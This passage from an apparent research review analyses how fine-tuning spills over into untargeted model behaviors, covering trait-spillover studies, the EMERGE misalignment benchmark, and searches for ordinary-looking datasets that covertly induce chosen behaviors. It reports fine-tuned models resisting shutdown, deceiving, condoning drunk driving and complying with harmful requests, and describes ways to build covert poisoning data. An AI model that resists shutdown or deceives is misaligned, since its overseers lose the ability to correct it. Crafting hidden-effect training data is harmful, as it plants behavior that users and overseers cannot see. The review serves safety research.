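Wang and colleagues found a sign of such a hidden change when they mixed correct and incorrect training answers. The toxic persona feature became clearly more active when only 5% of the answers were incorrect, although the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% incorrect answers for health advice and 75% for code. The experiment varied the share of incorrect answers rather than the number of training steps, so it shows that the feature is more sensitive than the behavioral test, but not that it changes earlier in a single run.

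Internal signals don't always give a useful warning of misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that in one set of runs, the direction of the weight changes shifted suddenly around step 200, but misalignment scores did not change at that point.

Some indirect evidence suggests that refusal could change before misalignment appears. Cao and colleagues weakened refusal with 200 everyday examples. According to The Decoder, training on only 500 different insecure-code examples produced little misalignment, while 6,000 produced a lot. But the two experiments used different models and data, and harmless instructions may weaken refusal faster than insecure code does. There is no similar comparison for sycophancy. Baek and colleagues found that sycophancy can increase without much misalignment following, which makes it an unlikely first stage, but their finding doesn't show when sycophancy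 changes during training on bad advice.

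## Studies that measure many traits at once

Most experiments on fine-tuning measured only a few behaviors, so they can't show whether assistant-style behaviors change more than others. Three studies from 2026 are the closest tests. In October, Hunter and colleagues induced 24 traits one at a time and measured what happened to the other 23. In November, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues tracked eight kinds of misbehavior in 104 fine-tuned models (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*). Ye and colleagues built thousands of ordinary-looking datasets that cause unexpected behavior. All three teams scored their fine-tuned models only at the end of training, so the results help show whether changes are concentrated in a few behaviors and how general that pattern is, but not which behaviors change first.

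### Inducing one trait and measuring the rest

The 24 traits include narcissism, agreeableness and strictness about procedures, but not response length. Three of them are close to the suspected behaviors: sycophancy, compliance with requests to harm a particular person or group, and certainty, which runs from hedging to overconfidence.

Hunter and colleagues used the chat model Qwen3.5-9B, its base model, and a larger chat model, Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They induced each trait in up to four ways:

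- a system prompt asking for the trait
- eight example exchanges placed in the prompt
- supervised fine-tuning on 50 examples
- reinforcement learning, with a judge model's score for the trait as the reward

The base model had no system prompts and Nemotron had no example exchanges, which left 240 runs. The researchers discarded 24 runs that barely changed the trait they targeted and added 21 successful runs that pushed a trait the opposite way.

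The spillover from trait A onto trait B is

S(A → B) = z_B(after inducing A) − z_B(before),

where

z_B = (1/σ_B) · average of ln(q/(1 − q)), with q = (s + 0.5)/101.

Here s is the judge's score for one answer, from 0 to 100, and σ_B is the spread of the log-odds across prompts. The added 0.5 keeps scores of 0 and 100 from giving infinite log-odds. Suppose training for narcissism raises a model's sycophancy score from 50 to 70 on every prompt. The log-odds then rise from 0 to 0.84. If σ_B is 2, the spillover is 0.42.

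### How much is the same whatever the target

To find out how much of the spillover is drift, Hunter and colleagues used each trait's drift to forecast how individual runs would change that trait. For supervised fine-tuning, the forecasts had a Spearman correlation of 0.58 with the measured spillover, so drift accounts for about a third of the variance in the rankings (0.58² ≈ 0.34). Similar forecasts for steering reached only 0.15 to 0.26, so drift seems to matter more in fine-tuning. If the generality claim were right, drift would make up most of the spillover, and even the fine-tuning result falls short of that. Noise probably lowers the figure, since each condition had only one run.

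The table shows the three drifts that the researchers single out in Qwen3.5-9B, and the effect of training on neutral data.

| Trait | Drift | Change after neutral training |
|---|---|---|
| Caring about the user | −0.99 | −0.34 |
| Claiming to be sentient | +0.72 | +0.15 |
| Complying with requests to harm someone | +0.56 | +0.15 |

This looks like a weakening of the assistant character, which normally denies having feelings, refuses such requests and shows concern for the user. That interpretation is consistent with the 0.88 correlation between this model's drift and the difference between its base and chat versions.

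But neutral training produced only a fifth to a third as much movement on these traits. Across all 24 traits, its effects correlated at just 0.43 with the difference between the base and chat versions. Most of the drift therefore doesn't come from fine-tuning itself, so the trait datasets must share something that the neutral ones lack. It may be that many of them demonstrate traits that post-training discourages, such as spitefulness and power-seeking. Averaging over such traits could produce a drift away from the assistant, and milder traits might produce a different one.

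Neutral training data can also pass on traits of the model that wrote it. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ordinary answers written by three other models. Llama's traits moved toward the writer's when the writer was Qwen3-8B (correlation 0.90) or GPT-4.1 mini (0.71), but with a Nemotron model the correlation was 0.38, no better than chance. The main study's training answers came mostly from Claude Sonnet 4.6, so some of the drift it found may be imitation of Claude. Imitation would not explain why Qwen's drift resembles its base model so closely, unless Claude and the base model happen to differ from Qwen in similar ways.

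### Refusal, sycophancy and certainty

The models refused less after fine-tuning. Qwen3.5-9B drifted toward compliance by 0.56. Across the three models, training for spitefulness raised compliance by 1.2 on average, training for cooperation by 0.84 and training for a taste for risk by 0.65. Hunter and colleagues highlight cooperation as a benign trait with a harmful side effect. But much of that effect may just be drift, because fine-tuning for most other traits also raised compliance, at least in Qwen.

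Prompting barely affected refusal. A system prompt written to make the models comply did not raise compliance by as much as 0.2 in either chat model, and neither did eight examples of compliance in Qwen3.5-9B. Fine-tuning Qwen for unrelated traits weakened refusal more than openly asking for compliance did. A prompt that requests harmful behavior may itself make a model more likely to refuse, but the contrast is still evidence against the idea that every kind of perturbation changes refusal.

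Sycophancy rose and fell with narcissism, claims of superintelligence, risk-seeking and power-seeking, rather than with agreeableness or care for the user. This is surprising, especially since training for warmth made models agree with more false beliefs in the earlier experiment. Both results could be right if "sycophancy" refers to different behaviors in the two studies, as the word often does.

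The clearest result for certainty is that training models to be more certain lowered their agreeableness by 2.2 on average, far more than any of the drifts in the table. Hedging and agreeableness therefore seem to be linked, but the increase in certainty may not have caused the drop in agreeableness. Natural answers that express one trait usually carry cues about others, and a set of very confident answers may also sound blunt.

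### Three groups of traits

If the concentration claim is right, a few patterns should account for most of the changes. Hunter and colleagues tested this with a factor analysis of 19 of the traits, using 73 to 89 runs per model. Factor analysis is a way to find a small number of hidden variables that could explain why many measurements change together. The researchers first subtracted each method's average effect to remove the drift, so the factors describe how the runs differ from one another.

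Three factors accounted for about half of the variance across the 19 traits. If the traits were unrelated, three factors would account for about 16%, so the changes are concentrated, though about half of the variance remains unexplained by these factors. The first factor combines narcissism, claims of superintelligence, a taste for risk, power-seeking and sycophancy. The second contrasts agreeableness and care for the user with punitiveness and spite. The third combines honesty and humility, cooperation and rule-based ethics.

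Few of these are the assistant-style habits the claim describes. The analysis includes only one of the four suspected behaviors, sycophancy, because the researchers left out refusal and certainty as matters of safety and style. The factors also differ from the main pattern in the steering experiments, which ran from brief answers to initiative and elaboration. The two studies measured different behaviors, which may explain the difference. A factor analysis can only find patterns among the traits it includes, and several here, such as narcissism and claiming superintelligence, overlap in meaning.

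The same factors appeared in all three models. Each model's factors had a similarity of at least 0.92 to those of the other two, where 1 means identical. Shuffled data rarely exceeded 0.58. Since one of the models was a base model, post-training did not create this grouping. Post-training could still have created particular habits, and Qwen's base model may have learned from text that chat models wrote.

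### Small for each trait, large in total

Across the 237 successful runs, the average untargeted trait typically changed about a quarter as much as the target (a median ratio of 0.27). The target changed more than the average untargeted trait in all but three runs. If a few assistant-style behaviors absorbed most of every change, one might expect those behaviors to change more than the target.

The ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because it averages over 23 traits. If the target trait moves by 1 and the other 23 move by an average of 0.27, the movements of those 23 add up to 6.2. Most of the total change is then spillover, which could be spread evenly or concentrated in a few traits. The ratio also leaves out the direction of each change, so random noise increases it instead of canceling out.

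How a trait was induced mattered more than the model. To forecast the side effects of supervised fine-tuning, Hunter and colleagues compared several sources.

| Forecast from | Correlation with fine-tuning spillover |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning of the other two models | 0.71 |
| System prompts on the same model | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same model | 0.42 |
| Example exchanges, Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 0.67 |
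| Example exchanges, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.16 |

Likewise, the best predictor of how reinforcement learning changed a model was how it changed the other models (0.63). If the same behaviors were sensitive to every method, all the methods would have produced similar profiles.

The training answers may explain part of the difference. In supervised fine-tuning, all three models learned from the same 50 written answers per trait, so any incidental habits in those answers would have affected them all alike. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers, and only those that express the trait earn a high reward. Training with both methods on the same model-written answers would show whether the method itself matters.

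Effects between traits were also more symmetric under reinforcement learning. The effect of inducing trait A on trait B had a correlation of 0.56 with the effect of inducing B on A. For supervised fine-tuning, the correlation was only 0.18. Drift, the change that occurs whichever trait is trained, could cause much of this asymmetry. For example, if every run raises harmful compliance by 0.56 and lowers care for the user by 0.99, then training for care raises compliance by 0.56, while training for compliance lowers care by 0.99.

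The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 the trait definitions and asked it to predict the spillover, both without a theory and under various theories. Under one theory, fine-tuning mainly teaches surface style ("warmth, hedging, refusal lexicon, length"), and scores on other traits change where that style affects them. Claude's predictions without a theory had a correlation of about 0.35 with the measured spillover, and no theory clearly improved on that. If style were the main cause of spillover, telling Claude so should have helped, though Claude may be poor at working out what the theory implies.

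### A direction common to the fine-tuned models

Behavior alone can't show that the changes follow a few directions in a model's activations. In an earlier version of their experiment, Hunter and colleagues looked for such directions using 24 models they fine-tuned from Qwen3-8B-Base. For each model, they averaged the activations at a late layer over 50 neutral prompts and subtracted the original model's average.

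About 52% of the length of each of the 24 shifts lay along one common axis. The cosine similarity between pairs of shifts ranged from 0.09 to 0.84. These results are the best evidence here for a common movement inside the model.

Most of the change lies outside the axis. A shift of length 1 with a component of 0.52 along the axis has a perpendicular component of √(1 − 0.52²) ≈ 0.85. If the perpendicular components of two such shifts were orthogonal to each other, the shifts would have a cosine similarity of 0.52² ≈ 0.27. After the researchers removed the axis, traits that should be opposites, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources, pointed no further apart than random pairs.

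The axis is hard to interpret because the fine-tuning started from a base model. Any training on assistant answers teaches a base model to act as an assistant, and a common axis may represent only that. The chat model drifted the opposite way, toward the base model. Nobody has shown that both changes happen along the same axis, or that removing it would prevent the drift. Repeating the measurement on a chat model, including neutral datasets, would show whether fine-tuning moves chat models along a common direction and how much of that movement depends on the data.

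### Eight kinds of misbehavior

Domingues and colleagues designed their benchmark, EMERGE, to study emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned eight chat models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on each of 13 datasets, including bad advice about cars, health and finance, wrong mathematics, insecure code and sycophantic answers. They scored eight behaviors on 3,202 test items, leaving out items from the subject area of the training data.

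For 12 of the 13 datasets, each model was also trained on the same questions with good answers, as a matched control. On a scale where 1 is the worst possible result, the average change was −0.023 after good answers and 0.233 after bad ones. So fine-tuning by itself did not produce a general drift toward misbehavior here.

Training on the control data also did not weaken refusal of dangerous requests on average, whereas training on harmless instructions had done so in earlier experiments. The control data are mostly correct answers to factual and advice questions, so they may be more like the medical questions that left refusal intact than the everyday instructions that weakened it. The one clear exception was Ministral-3-14B after training on secure code, with a change of 0.275. Harmless code had also sharply weakened refusal in an older Ministral model.

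#### How the scale affects the ranking

To compare behaviors, Domingues and colleagues divide each increase by the room left for it:

Δ = (r′ − r)/(1 − r),

where r is the rate of a behavior before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after it. In Ministral-3-14B, harmful answers to dangerous requests started at 9.7% and rose by 58.1 percentage points on average, so Δ is 0.581/0.903 ≈ 0.64. Deception started at 57.8% and rose by 27.3 points, so Δ is 0.273/0.422 ≈ 0.65, or 0.64 in the paper, which averages over datasets and judges after scaling. An increase less than half as large therefore gets the same score, because deception had less than half as much room to increase.

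This affects one of the benchmark's main results. Deception showed the largest shift in 9 of the 13 datasets when measured by Δ, but averaging the paper's figures over the eight models gives a different ranking by raw increase.

| Behavior | Rate before | Increase (points) | Average Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-human statements | 0% | 23 | 0.23 |
| Deception | 54% | 21 | 0.43 |
| Discrimination | 9% | 21 | 0.24 |
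| Abusive content | 1% | 21 | 0.21 |
| Hallucination | 29% | 19 | 0.27 |
| Dangerous content | 6% | 16 | 0.17 |
| Sycophancy | 23% | 11 | 0.14 |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | 6% | 5 | 0.05 |

Deception has a large lead on only one of the two scales, though neither scale is wrong. On the raw scale, it is about level with three other behaviors. The deception score is also among the least reliable. Its two judge models' agreement with a human annotator was only 0.44 and 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

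#### Refusal and sycophancy in EMERGE

The average refusal rate changed little, by between −6.3 and +3.8 percentage points depending on the model. This is weak evidence that models can become misaligned without refusing less, because the average covers all eight sets of test items, and in many of them a refusal is not the expected answer. If each set counts equally, a 50-point drop in refusals of dangerous requests would lower the average by only about 6 points.

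Harmful answers to dangerous requests increased in seven of the eight models, by 3 to 58 points. Some of the new harmful answers may have replaced refusals and others safe, general answers, so a stable average doesn't show that refusal stayed intact. Separate refusal rates for the dangerous requests would show whether it did.

Sycophancy changed less than most other behaviors. Fine-tuning on bad answers made the models more likely to match a user's stated politics (Δ of 0.25) and to accept a user's wrong answer (0.13), but not to retract a correct answer when the user asked "Are you sure?" (0.005). This is further evidence that giving in to pushback is a separate behavior. These results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that sycophancy absorbs changes in general.

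The effects of training on sycophantic answers did spread, however. Across the eight models and the five behaviors left after exclusions, the average shift was 0.33, one of the larger effects in the benchmark. In an earlier experiment, such training had raised misalignment by less than 5 points. Domingues and colleagues chose the most overt version of each dataset, so the severity of the answers may explain the difference.

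### One pattern or several?

EMERGE reports that the eight behaviors it measures have an effective dimensionality of only 1.63, yet a single misalignment score leaves 40.5% of the variance in their profiles unexplained.

The effective dimensionality is the participation ratio, which Ong and colleagues also used for steering. It equals 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each pattern's share of the total variance. The first three patterns have shares of 0.775, 0.098 and 0.041, and the squares of all eight shares sum to about 0.61, which gives a ratio of 1.63. Shuffling the data gave 7.38. Using raw increases instead of Δ gave 1.67, so the scaling does not cause the concentration.

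The leading pattern raises all eight behaviors together. Deception dominates the second pattern, and help with weapons of mass destruction dominates the third. Refusal, hedging and length are not among the eight, so the result can't show that they form the leading pattern.

The calculation is also narrower than the concentration claim. Domingues and colleagues first subtracted each dataset's average profile, which leaves the differences between models trained on the same data. Those differences were very large, with an average Δ of 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, possibly because the training method left much of Qwen's unusual architecture unchanged. The leading pattern therefore largely separates models that are easy to change from models that are not. Testing the concentration claim would require perturbing one model in many ways.

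The 40.5% comes from a different comparison, which measures how poorly the eight questions from the original misalignment experiment predict a model's full profile, with differences between datasets included. Scores on those questions correlated strongly with the overall amount of change (0.84), but they explained only 28% of the variance in deception and 43% in sycophancy. Models trained on insecure code became more discriminatory and models trained on wrong mathematics became more deceptive, yet both scored zero on the questions. Among pairs of models with identical scores, the median difference in the behavior that differed most was 0.28, four times what sampling noise would produce.

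Different kinds of misbehavior tend to increase together in models that change a lot, but the training data still affect which ones increase. This fits the study of 24 traits, where a few patterns accounted for about half of the variance. In both studies, the overall amount of change in a model is not enough to predict which behaviors changed.

### Thousands of datasets with side effects

Ye and colleagues chose a side effect first and then searched for data that would cause it, whereas researchers usually start with a dataset and look for its side effects. Each dataset had about 150 questions with answers. It had to look like ordinary post-training data and make Qwen3-1.7B show the chosen behavior more often, without readers being able to guess what that behavior was. One search method had a language model repeatedly edit descriptions of datasets, keeping those that scored best. Another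 trained a model to rewrite answers so that training on them would make the behavior more likely.

The searches produced 9,119 candidate datasets, and 6,575 still raised the chosen behavior when a different judge scored the results. The eight target behaviors, with 517 to 1,279 datasets each, included speaking as if from the nineteenth century, condoning drunk driving, resisting shutdown, losing composure under criticism and preferring academic careers. After training on one dataset of breezy advice about cooking and school arithmetic, the model told a user who had drunk two glasses of wine that it was fine to drive home.

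Most of the datasets (72%) also raised the target behavior in all five other models tested, which had 1 to 14 billion parameters. The effects were often small, and some disappeared when the researchers trained the model again.

This variety counts against the strongest form of concentration, in which training can change only refusal, sycophancy, hedging and length. Some sets of ordinary questions and answers can make a model claim to live in the nineteenth century. But the search selected datasets for causing these particular behaviors, so the collection doesn't show how often ordinary-looking data have such effects.

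In a follow-up test, Ye and colleagues measured what else the datasets changed. They trained a new copy of Qwen3-1.7B on each of 540 datasets from an expanded collection and scored every copy on 18 behaviors. They counted a change as an effect only if it exceeded what training on random post-training data normally produced. Of the datasets, 96% caused at least one behavior besides their target, and the average was four.

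Three behaviors appeared in more than half of the models, regardless of which behavior was targeted: resisting shutdown (71%), endorsing a user's delusions (68%) and wanting to speed up AI development (56%). The researchers call these hubs. Even excluding hubs, 84% of the datasets caused at least one other untargeted behavior, with an average of 2.2. So a few behaviors respond to most of the datasets in this collection, but many others respond too.

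The hubs may partly be assistant-style habits under other names. Endorsing delusions is close to sycophancy. To explain the changes in resisting shutdown, Ye and colleagues suggest that training makes the model engage with questions it would otherwise answer with disclaimers or standard refusals. If so, a loss of hedging and refusal could look like a new attitude toward shutdown. However, they proposed this explanation for the original test questions, and resisting shutdown remained the most common hub after they rewrote those questions.

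Knowing that a behavior is a hub, meaning that many datasets cause it, can predict a dataset's effects better than reading the data. In a study of 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers who read the data named a behavior that the dataset caused 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Answering "resisting shutdown" every time would have been right for 43 of the 64 datasets, or 67%.

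The common effects may also come from the model that wrote the training answers. Gemma 4 31B wrote them for all 540 datasets, while the random post-training data came from other sources. Fine-tuned models tend to move toward the model whose answers they train on, so the hubs might reflect Gemma's own tendencies. Having several models write answers to the same questions would test this.

The results from the 540 datasets form a table suited to testing the concentration claim, because it covers many behaviors across hundreds of perturbations of one model. It would be straightforward to calculate the table's participation ratio and compare it with that of a shuffled table. Adding refusal, hedging and answer length to the 18 behaviors would then show whether these three belong to the leading pattern.
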